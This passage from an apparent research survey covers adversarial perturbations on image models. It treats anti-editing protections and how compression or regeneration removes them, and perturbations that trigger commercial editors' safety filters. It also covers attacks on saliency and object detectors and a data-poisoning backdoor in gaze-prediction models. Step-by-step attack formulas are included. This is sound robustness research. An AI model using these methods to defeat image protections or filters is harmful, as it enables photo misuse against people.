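These scores show that the edit changed, but not that it failed. PSNR would also have dropped if the model had dressed the men in different wedding suits, even though the misuse would have succeeded. *BODYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on software that undresses people in photos, likewise concluded from tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5 that PSNR and SSIM did not show whether the protection had prevented the abuse, and that earlier evaluations had probably overstated its value. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*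 (2025) found that a perturbation can even make the edit follow the instruction more closely.

The random seed, which sets the noise, also affects the result. Salman and colleagues searched for a seed that edited the original photo well, then reused it on the protected copy. Someone misusing the editor can try another seed if the first gives a poor result. *SPIN* (2026) uses a stricter test, with seeds that were not used to compute the perturbation.

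### Editors that read the photo through attention

PhotoGuard's successors first attacked different parts of the same pipeline. According to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), EditShield pushes the photo's latent away from its original value, and DiffusionGuard targets the earliest denoising steps. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses one perturbation for many photos, so owners don't have to compute a new one for each.

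Recent editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext instead use a transformer, which cuts both the photo and the unfinished output (the canvas) into patches and processes them together with the words of the instruction. In each layer, every canvas patch draws information from the text, the canvas and the photo in proportions that add up to 1, a mechanism called attention.

DeContext, a protection method from 2025, lowers the share of information the editor takes from the photo, on the theory that this prevents it from editing the photo. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Copying As Defense* that lowering this share is often the wrong approach. Suppose a canvas patch takes 0.2 of its information from the text, 0.3 from the canvas and 0.5 from the photo. Cutting the photo's share to zero raises the text's share to 0.4 and the canvas's to 0.6, so the editor follows the instruction more freely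 and may still draw a convincing fake. Raising the photo's share to 1 cuts off the instruction, so the editor copies the photo instead of editing it. This is the nullifying goal that Yeh and colleagues set for GANs.

To test the idea, they computed perturbations that either lowered or raised the photo's share in the same early layers of FLUX.1 Kontext, with the same budget and number of steps. Lowering it barely changed the edit success rate, from 81.6% to 80.7%, but raising it cut the rate to 5.1%. Their loss also penalises each canvas patch separately, because an average can hide failures on small regions such as a face, which covered only 49 of 1,024 patches in one full-body photo.

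Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, make attention less selective. For one patch, let $m$ be the share of attention that goes to the other image and $q$ the way that share divides among its patches. Their method increases the entropy

$$H_{\text{raw}} = m\,H(q) - m \log m$$

where $H(q)$ is largest when $q$ is spread evenly. A canvas patch that should copy an eye then draws on much of the photo at once. They apply this in both directions, from canvas to photo and from photo to canvas, and use an empty instruction instead of guessing the misuser's.

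The two studies disagree about the older methods. For the table, a vision-language model judged whether each edit succeeded, and lower figures mean better protection.

| Study and editor | Unprotected | PhotoGuard, encoder attack | DeContext | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grebe and colleagues, FLUX.2 | 79% | 10% | 24% | 3% |
| Grebe and colleagues, FIBO-Edit | 57% | 33% | 9% | 13% |
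| Abdel Magid and colleagues, FLUX.1 Kontext | 82% | 82% | 25% | 5% |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues, FIBO-Edit | 82% | 81% | 66% | 56% |

The first two rows cover 300 everyday edits and the last two cover 450 edits of full-body photos. PhotoGuard's encoder attack worked on FLUX.2 and had no effect on FLUX.1 Kontext, but the two tests also used different perturbation strengths. Grebe and colleagues chose a budget for each method by weighing protection against visible damage, and gave PhotoGuard a budget of 16 out of 255 on FLUX.2. Abdel Magid and colleagues used 12 throughout. Grebe and colleagues also ran DeContext for 100 steps in the main comparison, although its developers used 800. On 30 photos at a budget of 32, the longer run cut successful edits on FLUX.2 from 40% to 7% but made the perturbation much more visible.

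Some editors also pass the photo and the instruction to a vision-language model, which guides the denoising. An attack on the encoder does not block this second route. *DiE-VL* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two editors of this kind, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, on 200 instructions. A model scored how well each edit followed its instruction, from 0 to 10. Edits of unprotected photos scored 8.85 on Step1X-Edit and 9.29 on Qwen-Image-Edit. Two older attacks that rely on Step1X-Edit's encoder, EditShield and AdvDM, left the scores at 8.15 or higher, even on Step1X-Edit itself.

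DiE-VL attacks only the vision-language model. It perturbs the photo so that the model's internal features differ as much as possible from those for the original, across 60 combinations of system prompt and instruction. Scores fell to 1.10 and 2.39 on instructions not used in the optimisation. The same perturbed photo worked on both editors, probably because both use Qwen2.5-VL as their vision-language model.

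### Services that nobody outside can inspect

All of these methods need the parameters of the editor or of a component inside it, and OpenAI, Google and xAI don't publish theirs. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, computed older protections on the open model FLUX.2 Klein and sent 148 protected photos to GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack stopped 7.4%, 10.8% and 2.0% of edits respectively. The best older method, which its developers had designed to transfer, stopped 14.2%, 12.2% and 7.4%. Some of these edits might have failed without the perturbation, since editors also get some instructions wrong on unprotected photos.

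Nasery and colleagues then attacked the screening step, in which these services check each uploaded photo and refuse to edit prohibited material. They perturbed ordinary photos so that their features in eight public models resembled those of sexually explicit images. With a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255, GPT-Image-2 refused 100% of the protected photos, Gemini 88.5% and Grok 94.0%, whatever the instruction. With a budget of 4, tested on a subset of 48 photos, the rates were 50%, 17% and 23%.

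This protection works only where such a filter exists, so someone who misuses an editor running on their own computer avoids it. The services can also change their filters without notice, and Grok's refusal rate changed markedly between early and mid-June 2026.

### What survives sharing

Salman and colleagues warned in 2023 that cropping, filtering or rotating a protected photo might undo the protection. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) showed that heavier JPEG compression undermined PhotoGuard's encoder attack more reliably. JPEG discards fine detail that people barely notice, including much of a typical perturbation. *DCT-Shield* (2025) addresses this by computing the perturbation directly on the frequency values that JPEG uses.

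Grebe and colleagues ran the clearest test on a current editor, FLUX.2, with 300 edits. They divided the success rate on protected photos by the rate on unprotected photos after the same processing, so 100% means no protection remains. The "hardened" versions use expectation over transformation, which extends Ruiz and colleagues' averaging over blurs to random cropping, resizing, rotation and compression.

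| Processing before the edit | Budget 4 | Budget 8, hardened | Budget 16, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Cropping | 96% | 30% | 10% |
| Resizing | 93% | 9% | 2% |
| Rotation | 95% | 35% | 11% |
| JPEG | 99% | 49% | 10% |
| JPEG, then resizing | 102% | 55% | 16% |
| Regeneration by a diffusion model | 98% | 94% | 53% |
| Visible change to the photo (LPIPS) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

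The almost invisible version, which had the best headline results, lost nearly all its effect after any processing. The last version survived ordinary processing, but its LPIPS distance from the original was eight times as large. An owner therefore cannot yet get a perturbation that is both faint and durable.

DiE-VL held up better under resizing, but its resistance to JPEG compression depended on the editor. It used a perturbation budget of 16 and included compression down to quality 80 in its optimisation. At that quality, the average score on 50 tasks was 2.10 on Step1X-Edit and 6.52 on Qwen-Image-Edit, compared with more than 9 for unprotected photos. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test whether their attack survives such processing.

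Regeneration is the hardest test for these protections. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,100 editing tasks on six protections, including PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard, all computed on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with a perturbation budget of 16. As in the PhotoGuard tests, the measure was PSNR between edits of the protected photos and edits of the originals.

| Processing before the edit | Protected photos, range over six methods | Unprotected photos, same processing |
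|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8–16.0 dB | Identical |
| JPEG | 16.3–18.4 dB | 22.2 dB |
| Regeneration by a different kind of model | 17.5–19.4 dB | 19.6 dB |

JPEG compression partly restored the editor's ability to edit protected photos. Regeneration closed most of the remaining gap to unprotected photos, but it also altered the photos. The researchers did not need to know which protection the owner had used.

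Tools that protect artists' styles have the same problem, though they aim to stop a model from learning a style from an artist's pictures rather than from editing one photo. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested popular tools with millions of downloads. In their user study, low-effort processing bypassed all the tools.

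### The owner moves first

An owner computes the perturbation once and can't change it after other people have copied the photo. Someone who wants to misuse the photo can choose an editor later, including one that did not exist when the owner posted the photo. If a photo had an independent 90% chance of resisting each of five unrelated editors, it would have only a 59% chance of resisting all five.

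Switching models doesn't always let a misuser get around the protection. The protections from *Purify Once, Edit Freely* were about as disruptive on Stable Diffusion v2.0 as on v1.5, the version they were designed to attack. Perturbations that Grebe and colleagues computed on a compressed version of FLUX.2 kept edit success at 6% or less on four related models, including a much smaller one. Grebe and colleagues also protected single photos against FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit at once, leaving success rates of 1.7% and 7.7% at a budget of 12. Because these tests covered close relatives or editors known in advance, the results on closed services are a better guide to an unrelated model.

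Zhao and colleagues point out a further difference from classification, where a perturbation that fails to transfer to another classifier fails only on that model. If a perturbation fails on one image generator, that generator may output a clean copy of the photo, which can then be used in every editor, including the one the owner had defended against. *BlurGuard* (2025) notes that once an unprotected version is public, such as an older copy, a misuser can edit that instead.

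Salman and colleagues proposed that developers help protect pictures by training each new model to respond to existing protective perturbations. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) tests a related idea, in which the developer of an open model alters its autoencoder (the encoder and decoder) so that a trigger in a published picture makes the model output a preset image instead of an edit. On unprotected pictures, the altered autoencoder was about as accurate as the original (27.7 dB, against 27.2 dB for the original). The defense would protect owners only if misusers ran the altered model.

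People who build these protections usually reply that they only need to make misuse harder. Salman and colleagues never expected to stop it completely, since anyone skilled with Photoshop could already fake a photo. They were concerned that diffusion models had made faking easy for people without skill or expensive equipment. On that view, a protection that stops casual misusers is worthwhile even if determined ones get past it.

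How much harder protection makes misuse depends on what the misuser has to do. Protecting one photo took about 10 minutes with DiE-VL and 15 minutes with the method of Nasery and colleagues, on a professional GPU. Regenerating one took about a minute on a consumer GPU, after a few hours of training that a misuser would need to do only once. Many casual misusers wouldn't go to that trouble. But if a website compresses and resizes every upload, a faint perturbation may be useless before any misuser sees the photo, so misuse would be no harder. The argument that protection makes misuse harder is stronger for the refusals that Nasery and colleagues triggered, which persisted in every test after JPEG compression or resizing, and in about three quarters of cases after a crop like those on social media. The strongest countermeasure the researchers tried cut refusals to between 6% and 11%, but it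 took extra computing and visibly degraded the photo.

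## How are saliency models attacked?

The output of a saliency model usually goes to another program, such as one that crops photos or compresses video, so an attacker only needs the model to mark the wrong place and doesn't have to produce a convincing picture. Researchers began attacking both kinds of saliency model in 2019. For models that predict fixation maps, which are continuous, they altered the input so that its hidden features matched those of a guide image. For models that predict salient object masks, which have only two classes, they adapted attacks on segmentation models.

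### Fixation prediction

Borji and colleagues attacked a hidden layer instead of the output map. Their main example is SalGAN, whose bottleneck holds 1,024 feature maps. Each is a 6×8 grid of numbers that records roughly where in the image one learned feature appears. The targeted attack works as follows:

1. Choose a guide image $G$ whose fixation map the model should return. Run it through the network as far as the bottleneck and keep 32 of the 1,024 feature maps, evenly spaced.
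2. Run the current version of the attacked photo, $x_t$, through the same layers and keep the maps in the same 32 positions.
3. Compute the average KL divergence between the 32 pairs.
4. Compute the gradient of that average with respect to the photo, rescale it and take a small step that lowers the divergence.
5. Repeat until the model's fixation map for the photo is close enough to its map for the guide, or until the steps run out.

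With $F_n$ as the $n$th selected feature map, the loss and the update are

$$L = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{n=1}^{32} \mathrm{KL}\big(F_n(x_t),\, F_n(G)\big), \qquad g_t = \nabla_{x_t} L$$

$$\Delta_t = 0.07 \cdot \frac{g_t - \min(g_t)}{\max(g_t) - \min(g_t) + 10^{-8}}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.002\,\Delta_t$$

on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The positions in step 2 have to match because each position corresponds to one feature, and comparing mismatched maps made the attack fail. How many maps the attacker needs depends on the model. On GazeGAN, another fixation model, 32 worked about as well as all 1,024, probably because many of its maps are near-duplicates. On SALICON, 64 were enough for a good attack but still fell short of the full set.

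The gradient passes only through the layers up to the bottleneck, so the attacker doesn't need the decoder's parameters. But the stopping rule uses the final map, so an attacker who can't run the whole model has to guess when to stop.

For an untargeted attack, Borji and colleagues replace the guide with the clean photo and add the step instead of subtracting it. As with untargeted attacks on translation models, the published formula gives a gradient of zero at the clean photo, where the attack begins. The attack worked, so the code must have moved the image away from that starting point somehow, if only through rounding errors that the rescaling magnified. The rescaling also turns every gradient into a number between 0 and 0.07, so a targeted attack can only lower pixel values and an untargeted one can only raise them. The useful signal is in how much more some values change than others.

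The attack was tested on five network designs and their variants, including a pix2pix network trained to output fixation maps. The table gives the correlation (CC) between each model's map and the human map for the original photo. The "two sizes" versions process a full-size and a shrunken copy of the image and combine the results.

| Model | Version | CC, clean | CC, targeted | CC, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
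| SALICON | One size | 0.700 | 0.266 | −0.307 |
| SALICON | Two sizes | 0.748 | 0.279 | −0.262 |
| SalGAN | One size | 0.703 | 0.365 | −0.471 |
| SalGAN | Two sizes | 0.719 | 0.373 | −0.454 |
| GazeGAN | One size | 0.796 | 0.388 | −0.424 |
| GazeGAN | Two sizes | 0.808 | 0.419 | −0.356 |
| pix2pix | One size | 0.766 | 0.289 | −0.164 |
| pix2pix | Two sizes | 0.773 | 0.313 | −0.188 |
| DVA | One size | 0.774 | 0.308 | −0.400 |
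| DVA | Two sizes | 0.782 | 0.312 | −0.373 |

A perfect targeted attack would make the model return a good map for the wrong photo. In the reference scores from Bylinskii and colleagues, the human map for a different photo has a CC of 0.20, and a plain blob at the centre has 0.38. Most CC scores under targeted attack fall between these two. sAUC, which discounts the general tendency to look at the centre, fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, which is chance level. The two studies used different test photos, so the comparison is only approximate.

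Under the untargeted attack, the models gave their highest values to places where few people looked, as shown by CC values well below zero. A blank map would have a CC of about zero. SIM, the overlap with the human map, was at most 0.07, while a perfectly even map would score about 0.33.

Earlier work on classifiers suggested that networks which process an image at several sizes resist perturbations better. The table gives little support for that in saliency models. Under the targeted attack, the two-size versions kept a lead of 0.03 or less, and most of them had a similar lead before the attack. An attacker can target the layer where the two streams merge. In the two-size SALICON, attacks on earlier layers had little effect on the output, but attacks on the merging layer were much more effective.

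The depth of the attacked layer affected success in single-stream models too, not just the perturbation's appearance. Attacks on shallow layers, which respond to edges and texture, usually failed. Borji and colleagues also compared SalGAN's hidden maps for the clean and the attacked photo. The maps stayed similar until the seventh layer, which responds to a large area of the image and encodes objects more than texture. When the attack targeted the output map, the hidden maps diverged at about the same depth.

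Most of the change came in the first 20 steps. When the untargeted attack used NSS (the average predicted value at the points people fixated) as its loss, the score unexpectedly improved for the first few steps. This happened because the model's map concentrated on the most obvious object before moving off it altogether.

Researchers have also run into such perturbations by accident. *Deep Saliency Prior for Reducing Visual Distraction* (2021), which is about editing photos to make distracting parts less eye-catching, includes an example in which the researchers optimised added noise until a fixation model's prediction for those parts dropped. The model then predicted that they would draw little attention, although they still stood out to a person. Anyone who uses a fixation model to judge whether a design or an advertisement attracts attention faces the same problem, since software that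 optimises the score may raise it without making the design more eye-catching.

### Salient object detection

*ROSA* (Li, Li and Yu, 2019) introduced an attack on salient object detectors that is nearly identical to DAG, the segmentation attack that drops a pixel from its summed loss once the pixel's label is wrong. Salient object detection has only two classes, salient and not salient, so each pixel has one possible wrong label and the attacker doesn't have to choose a target label.

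Each step raises the wrong class's score and lowers the right class's score over all the pixels still classified correctly. No step changes any pixel value by more than a fixed amount, $\alpha$. The attack ends when no correctly classified pixels are left, when it reaches the maximum number of steps, or when the total change to any pixel value reaches the budget.

That last condition makes the attack weaker than PGD. PGD moves every value by the same amount and, when a value reaches the limit, clips it there and continues. In this attack, the value with the largest gradient moves by $\alpha$ and the others move in proportion to their gradients. If one value's gradient is always ten times another's, the second has moved by only 2 when the first reaches the limit of 20 and the attack stops.

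Li and colleagues computed perturbations, limited to 20 out of 255, on DSS, a network that labels every pixel in one pass. They then gave the same perturbed images to eight detectors. The scores are F-beta on HKU-IS, a standard set of test photos.

| Model | What it labels | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSS | Pixels | 87.1% | 51.1% |
| DCL | Pixels | 86.8% | 56.8% |
| RFCN | Pixels | 87.7% | 75.4% |
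| Amulet | Pixels | 84.9% | 75.6% |
| UCF | Pixels | 81.6% | 75.0% |
| MDF | Segments | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| LEGS | Segments | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| MC | Segments | 75.3% | 74.7% |

The last three models first divide the photo into regions of similar colour, or propose candidate objects, and then predict the saliency of each region separately from its own features and its surroundings. All three were almost unaffected. Li and colleagues call this kind of model "quite robust" against gradient attacks. They explain that neighbouring regions share surroundings, so the same pixel affects the predictions for many of them. The attack may need to brighten a pixel to change one region's prediction and darken it to change another's, in which case the gradients cancel.

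Any model with many outputs has this conflict, not just segment-based ones, and attacks on pixel-wise models succeed anyway because neighbouring outputs mostly agree. More importantly, the experiment never used the gradients that the explanation is about. It generated all the perturbations on DSS and only tested whether they transferred to the three segment-based models.

Surviving a transferred perturbation is weak evidence that a model is robust. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of salient object detection, used a version of DAG to compute perturbations on three pixel-wise networks, then tested them on the other networks. PiCANet, the most accurate of the three, had a maximum F-beta of 0.848 on clean photos. Perturbations computed on the other two networks lowered this to 0.842 and 0.844, a smaller loss than MDF's, but perturbations computed on PiCANet itself lowered it to 0.253. In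 the kind of transfer test that Li and colleagues ran, PiCANet would have looked as robust as the segment-based models.

DCL is another problem for the explanation. It combines a pixel-wise stream with a second stream that pools features by segment, yet it lost 30 points, more than any model except DSS. Li and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers strongly to DCL because its structure resembles that of DSS. If so, the segment-based models may have been less affected because they resemble DSS least.

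There is some independent evidence that grouping pixels helps against ordinary noise. Wang and colleagues compared three older detectors with hand-designed rules, most of which work on small groups of similar pixels, with three deep networks. Strong random noise cut the older detectors' average score by 0.104 and the deep networks' by 0.282. The deep networks still scored slightly higher under this noise, at 0.550 against 0.523, because they started far ahead. Random noise also isn't an attack. A proper test would hold the segments fixed and sum the gradients over all of them. That is slow, because these models evaluate hundreds of segments per photo, but it would not stop a determined attacker.

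### How bad a direct attack gets

The 51% for DSS is also a poor guide to the worst case. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues raised the limit from 20 to 25 and attacked a version of DSS they had trained on more photos. Its F-beta fell from 87.5% to 0.74% on HKU-IS, and to below 1% on three other datasets. The slightly higher limit seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the attack's strength probably depends heavily on its settings or on which trained version of the model is attacked.

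The mean absolute error in the second test was 0.75, which means that the attacked model missed the object and marked most of the background as salient, so the mask was almost inverted. If the attack had only erased the object from the mask, the error would equal the share of the photo that the object fills, which is usually far less than 0.75.

Wang and colleagues' direct attacks left the three networks with maximum F-beta scores of 0.248 to 0.263, which is probably close to the lowest the measure allows. The maximum is taken over all thresholds, and one threshold always marks the whole photo as salient. For an object that fills a fifth of the photo, that mask has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F-beta of 0.245. These attacks seem milder than Li and colleagues' mostly because Li and colleagues used a single threshold per image, which lets the score fall to zero.

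These perturbations averaged about 0.0035 on a 0-to-1 scale by DAG's measure, or roughly one brightness level out of 255, yet they cut the three networks' average score by 0.58. Random noise with a typical size of 25 levels cut it by only 0.04.

### Newer detectors, and detectors with depth

The networks in those tests date from 2019 or earlier. *LeNo* (Wang, Wan and Tang, 2023) attacked detectors published from 2018 to 2022, using 10 steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 20. Three of these models also take a depth map, which records how far away each point is and can separate an object from a background of similar colour. The attack changed only the colour image.

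| Model | Input | How the perturbation was made | F-beta, clean | F-beta, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GateNet | Colour | On GateNet | 0.944 | 0.274 |
| EDNet | Colour | On GateNet | 0.948 | 0.435 |
| PFSNet | Colour | On GateNet | 0.946 | 0.594 |
| BBSNet | Colour and depth | On BBSNet | 0.907 | 0.340 |
| MobileSal | Colour and depth | On BBSNet | 0.936 | 0.771 |
| CoNet | Colour and depth | On BBSNet | 0.895 | 0.795 |

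The first three rows are for ECSSD and the last three for NJU2K, two standard test sets. Saliency models have become more accurate since 2019, but this has not protected them from attacks. GateNet starts well above DSS and still loses 67 points.

The BBSNet result is more surprising because half of its input, the depth map, was intact. A person could still find the object from its outline in that map. BBSNet scored 0.340 on NJU2K and only 0.198 on another set, so the way it combines the two inputs let the corrupted colour features override the depth. The scores of MobileSal and CoNet fell much less, but both models were tested only on perturbations computed on BBSNet, so their scores have the same weakness as those of the segment-based models. The attack also left the depth map unchanged, so these are not worst-case figures for any of the three.

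The same study compared attacks on GateNet using the HKU-IS dataset. PGD reduced F-beta from 0.943 to 0.313, and FGSM, which takes one step, reduced it to 0.772. The attack from *ROSA*, which was designed for saliency models, took up to 30 steps and reduced it only to 0.800. It may have been weaker than FGSM because it stops early, although the attacks also used different step sizes.

### The object that a group of photos share

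Co-salient object detection marks the object that appears in every photo of a group, such as the same kind of animal in different scenes. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2020) attacked it in *Can You Spot the Chameleon?* to protect privacy, since such software could pick out a person's belongings from photos they share online. The attacker in their scenario is the photo's owner, as in most work on image editors.

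Attacking co-saliency detection is harder than attacking one image because the group of images can grow after the owner posts the photo, and the detectors differ so much that a perturbation computed on one may not work on the next. The Jadena attack therefore doesn't use a co-saliency detector. It computes features with ResNet50, an ordinary image classifier, and tries to make the object stop standing out in them.

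Jadena changes the photo $x$ in two ways, by multiplying each pixel by an exposure value $\theta_e$ and by adding noise $\theta_n$:

$$x^* = \theta_e \cdot x + \theta_n, \qquad \|\theta_n\|_\infty \leq 16$$

A penalty keeps the exposure smooth across the image, so it resembles uneven lighting instead of speckle. The loss is the standard deviation of each feature map, averaged over the maps from ResNet50's early stages. If a feature has the value 9 on the dog and 1 on an equal area of lawn, its standard deviation is 4. If it has the value 5 on both, the standard deviation is 0 and that map no longer distinguishes the dog from the lawn. To extend the attack to groups of photos, Gao and colleagues join the photo's feature maps to those of other photos and minimize the standard deviation of the combined maps. Flipped and rotated copies of the same photo worked about as well as other photos from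 the group.

On Cosal2015, a set of 2,015 images in 50 groups, Jadena cut the F-beta of GICD, a leading detector at the time, from 0.780 to 0.375. It cut GCAGC's score from 0.828 to 0.596, and that of PoolNet, an ordinary salient object detector that also does well on this task, from 0.763 to 0.462. Gao and colleagues also report a success rate, the share of photos for which the predicted mask overlaps the correct one by less than half, of 69% against GICD. GICD already failed by this measure on 24% of unaltered photos, so the attack made it fail on about 59% of the photos it would otherwise have handled.

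Noise alone raised GICD's failure rate by 29 points and exposure alone by 9, while the two together raised it by 45. The exposure change has no fixed limit and is constrained only by the smoothness penalty, so a comparison with noise-only attacks isn't quite fair. Against CBCD, an older detector based on colour histograms, however, exposure did far more damage than noise.

Gao and colleagues also attacked ordinary salient object detectors, and their baseline results show that testing with only one attack can make a detector look robust when it isn't. With full access to the model and 20 steps, PoolNet failed on only 16% of photos under I-FGSM, compared with 14% without any attack. Under the momentum version of I-FGSM, with the same perturbation limit and number of steps, it failed on 94%.

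Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation*, went further in an attack on segmentation models and used no recognition network. They trained a diffusion model to generate photos from masks, which gives an estimate of how likely a photo $x$ is for a given mask $y$. Bayes' rule then gives the direction in which the correct mask becomes less likely:

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

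Both terms on the right come from the diffusion model, run with the mask and without it. Stepping against this gradient makes the photo match its mask less well, regardless of which segmentation model later processes it.

### Poisoned training data and the newest models

The newest attack on gaze prediction changes the training data instead of the photo. *Follow My Eyes* (Romero, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict a scanpath, the ordered sequence of a person's fixations, with a position and duration for each. Its main target, GazeFormer, takes a photo and a request such as "find the fork". Eye-tracking data is expensive, so developers often reuse public datasets, and an attacker could slip altered examples into one. A model trained on that dataset could then have a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input.

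The trigger was a white square covering about 0.9% of the photo, an invisible character in the request, or both. In one attack, Romero and colleagues replaced the correct scanpath for each poisoned example with the path that a clean model predicts for "knife" in the same photo. In the other, they kept the correct path but inserted two extra fixations to make the search take longer. Both kinds of false label vary with the photo, because a single fixed path would be easy to spot in the data.

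The delay attack altered 540 of the 21,622 training examples. With the double trigger, it succeeded on 93.5% of inputs and added roughly 0.2 seconds to the predicted search. With the white square alone and the same number of altered examples, it succeeded on 6.9%, against 5.5% for a clean model. The misdirection attack reached 61%, but that figure is the relative drop in how often the predicted search ends on the requested object, so a search that ended on an empty part of the table would count as much as one that ended on the knife. None of the five defences tested removed the backdoors and left the model usable. The study did not measure the effect on any system that uses predicted scanpaths.

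This result doesn't show how GazeFormer would respond to a small optimised change in the photo, because backdoors and adversarial perturbations exploit different weaknesses. Romero and colleagues describe the robustness of scanpath models as largely unexplored.

Other recent attacks target related tasks. *Robust SAM* (2025) attacks Segment Anything, a model that outlines any object a user marks with a point or a box, and its perturbations work with either kind of prompt. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) again attacks a hidden layer, this time the attention layers of object detectors, which draw boxes around objects. It cut the average precision of the detector DETR from 42.1 to 0.97, while the strongest earlier attack left it at about four times that.

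As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tested either kind of perturbation, aimed at the output or at a hidden layer, on a current fixation predictor. The models that Borji and colleagues attacked all date from 2019 or earlier. The DeepGaze family would be an obvious place to start because DeepGaze II is built on an unchanged object-recognition network. An attacker who obtained that network would already have nearly all the parameters that a feature-space attack needs.

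## Does the pattern of a perturbation matter more than its size?

A small perturbation works only if it has the right pattern, meaning that it changes the right pixels in the right directions. When the values of an effective perturbation are shuffled to different places in the image, segmentation models recover almost completely. But a larger perturbation with the same pattern usually does more damage, so the shuffling result doesn't justify the claim, often made in papers on pixel-to-pixel attacks since 2017, that pattern matters more than size.

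### The shuffle test

Xie and colleagues tested this on perturbations from DAG, their attack on segmentation models. They randomly shuffled the rows or columns of each perturbation, added the result to the original photo and measured the model's accuracy again. Shuffling preserves the largest change, the average change and every other norm, so the original and shuffled perturbations are the same size. The researchers averaged the results over three shuffles and tested two network designs, each trained on two sets of photos.

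| Network | Training photos | mIoU, clean | mIoU, perturbed | mIoU, shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-Alex | 9,610 | 48.04% | 3.98% | 48.04% |
| FCN-Alex | 10,582 | 48.92% | 3.98% | 48.91% |
| FCN-VGG | 9,610 | 65.49% | 4.09% | 65.47% |
| FCN-VGG | 10,582 | 67.09% | 4.18% | 67.08% |

The same thing happened with object detectors. The original perturbations cut the average precision of four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN from 58.7–72.1% to below 6%. The shuffled ones lowered it by at most half a percentage point.

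A four-pixel example shows why the order of the changes matters. Suppose a unit in the network adds up its inputs with the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the perturbation changes the four pixels by 2, −2, 2 and −2. Each change raises the sum by 2, so it rises by 8 in total. If the same changes are reordered as 2, 2, −2 and −2, they cancel and the sum stays the same. Of the six possible orders, four give 0, one gives 8 and one gives −8. In a real photo with hundreds of thousands of values, a random order has practically no chance of matching the signs of the weights.

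Borji and colleagues report that shuffled perturbations also fail against fixation models, but they give no figures, so it isn't clear whether the recovery was as complete. Li and colleagues' defence in *ROSA* relies on the same fragility, breaking up fine noise patterns before the detector processes the photo.

### What shuffling can't show

Xie and colleagues concluded that a perturbation's spatial structure, "instead of its magnitude", fools the network. Their test can't show that magnitude doesn't matter, because both versions of each perturbation had the same magnitude.

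The perturbations were also very small, typically changing a colour value by about 0.4 brightness levels out of 255, by the paper's measure. Random noise that faint should not harm a network, so the recovery after shuffling is unsurprising. A more informative test would enlarge the shuffled perturbation until it did as much damage as the original and report how much larger it had to be.

For small changes, a little algebra makes the relationship clear. Write the perturbation as $\delta = s\,u$, where $s$ is its size and $u$ is its pattern, scaled to a norm of 1. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its inputs, then

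$$\|f(x + s\,u) - f(x)\| \approx s\,\|J u\|$$

The damage is the product of the perturbation's size $s$ and $\|Ju\|$, which depends on its pattern $u$. Doubling $s$ doubles the damage for any pattern, and a better pattern increases the damage at any size. Asking which matters more in general therefore makes little sense, but we can measure how much larger an unstructured perturbation must be to do as much damage as an optimised one.

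Other studies confirm that size matters. Doubling the perturbation budget made Ruiz and colleagues' attack on GANimation far more effective, and strong random noise, which has no designed pattern, lowered the scores of the deep salient object detectors that Wang, Lai and colleagues surveyed.

Shuffling also destroys both the perturbation's own texture, such as a fine diagonal grain, and its alignment with the photo, such as changes that follow the outline of a dog. Adding the intact perturbation to a different photo could separate the two effects, because it keeps the texture but loses the alignment.

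Universal perturbations, which work on many photos, come close to that test, because a single pattern can't line up with the contents of all of them. Choi and colleagues computed such perturbations for their image-to-image models by maximising the average damage over many images, and found them only slightly less effective than perturbations made for one image. However, they limited the universal perturbations to 16 out of 255 and the single-image ones to 8. Their vulnerability index tends to rise with this limit, so the gap at equal limits is probably wider than they report. Texture alone can therefore damage these models, but aligning the perturbation with the photo's contents seems to make it more effective.

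### The missing test on image translation

No published study appears to have run the shuffle test on an image translation network. Che and colleagues, whose attack covers both image translation and saliency prediction, cite Xie and colleagues for the claim that a perturbation's pattern matters more than its size, and list it as one of two observations that inspired their method. They therefore designed the attack to preserve the perturbation's structure while keeping it small. The claim may well hold for image translation, but the evidence for it comes from segmentation and object detection.

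The closest evidence comes from Choi and colleagues, who found that random noise changed outputs only about as much as it changed inputs, even on CycleGANs. Shuffling an attack's perturbation would be a slightly different test, because the shuffled perturbation would be somewhat larger than the noise. Noise drawn uniformly between −8 and 8 has a typical size of 4.6, while an attack that takes many signed steps can leave a large share of values near the limit of 8.

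Combining the baseline with results from Ruiz and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much larger random noise must be to match an attack. Their attack on a CycleGAN that turns zebras into horses changed the output by about ten times the limit on the input. If random noise only passes through at its original strength, it would need a typical size of about 60 brightness levels to do the same damage, compared with a limit of about 6 for the attack. However, this estimate mixes two studies, and a network is unlikely to respond in proportion to noise that strong.

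The advantage of optimised attacks over random noise looks smaller for diffusion editors. In the PhotoGuard tests, the two optimised attacks changed the edited picture less than twice as much as random noise did.

Wang and colleagues shifted the inputs of pix2pix by one pixel and showed that a translation network can fail without any added perturbation. This differs from a shuffle test, which rearranges the perturbation rather than the picture.

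### The attacked layer and the loss

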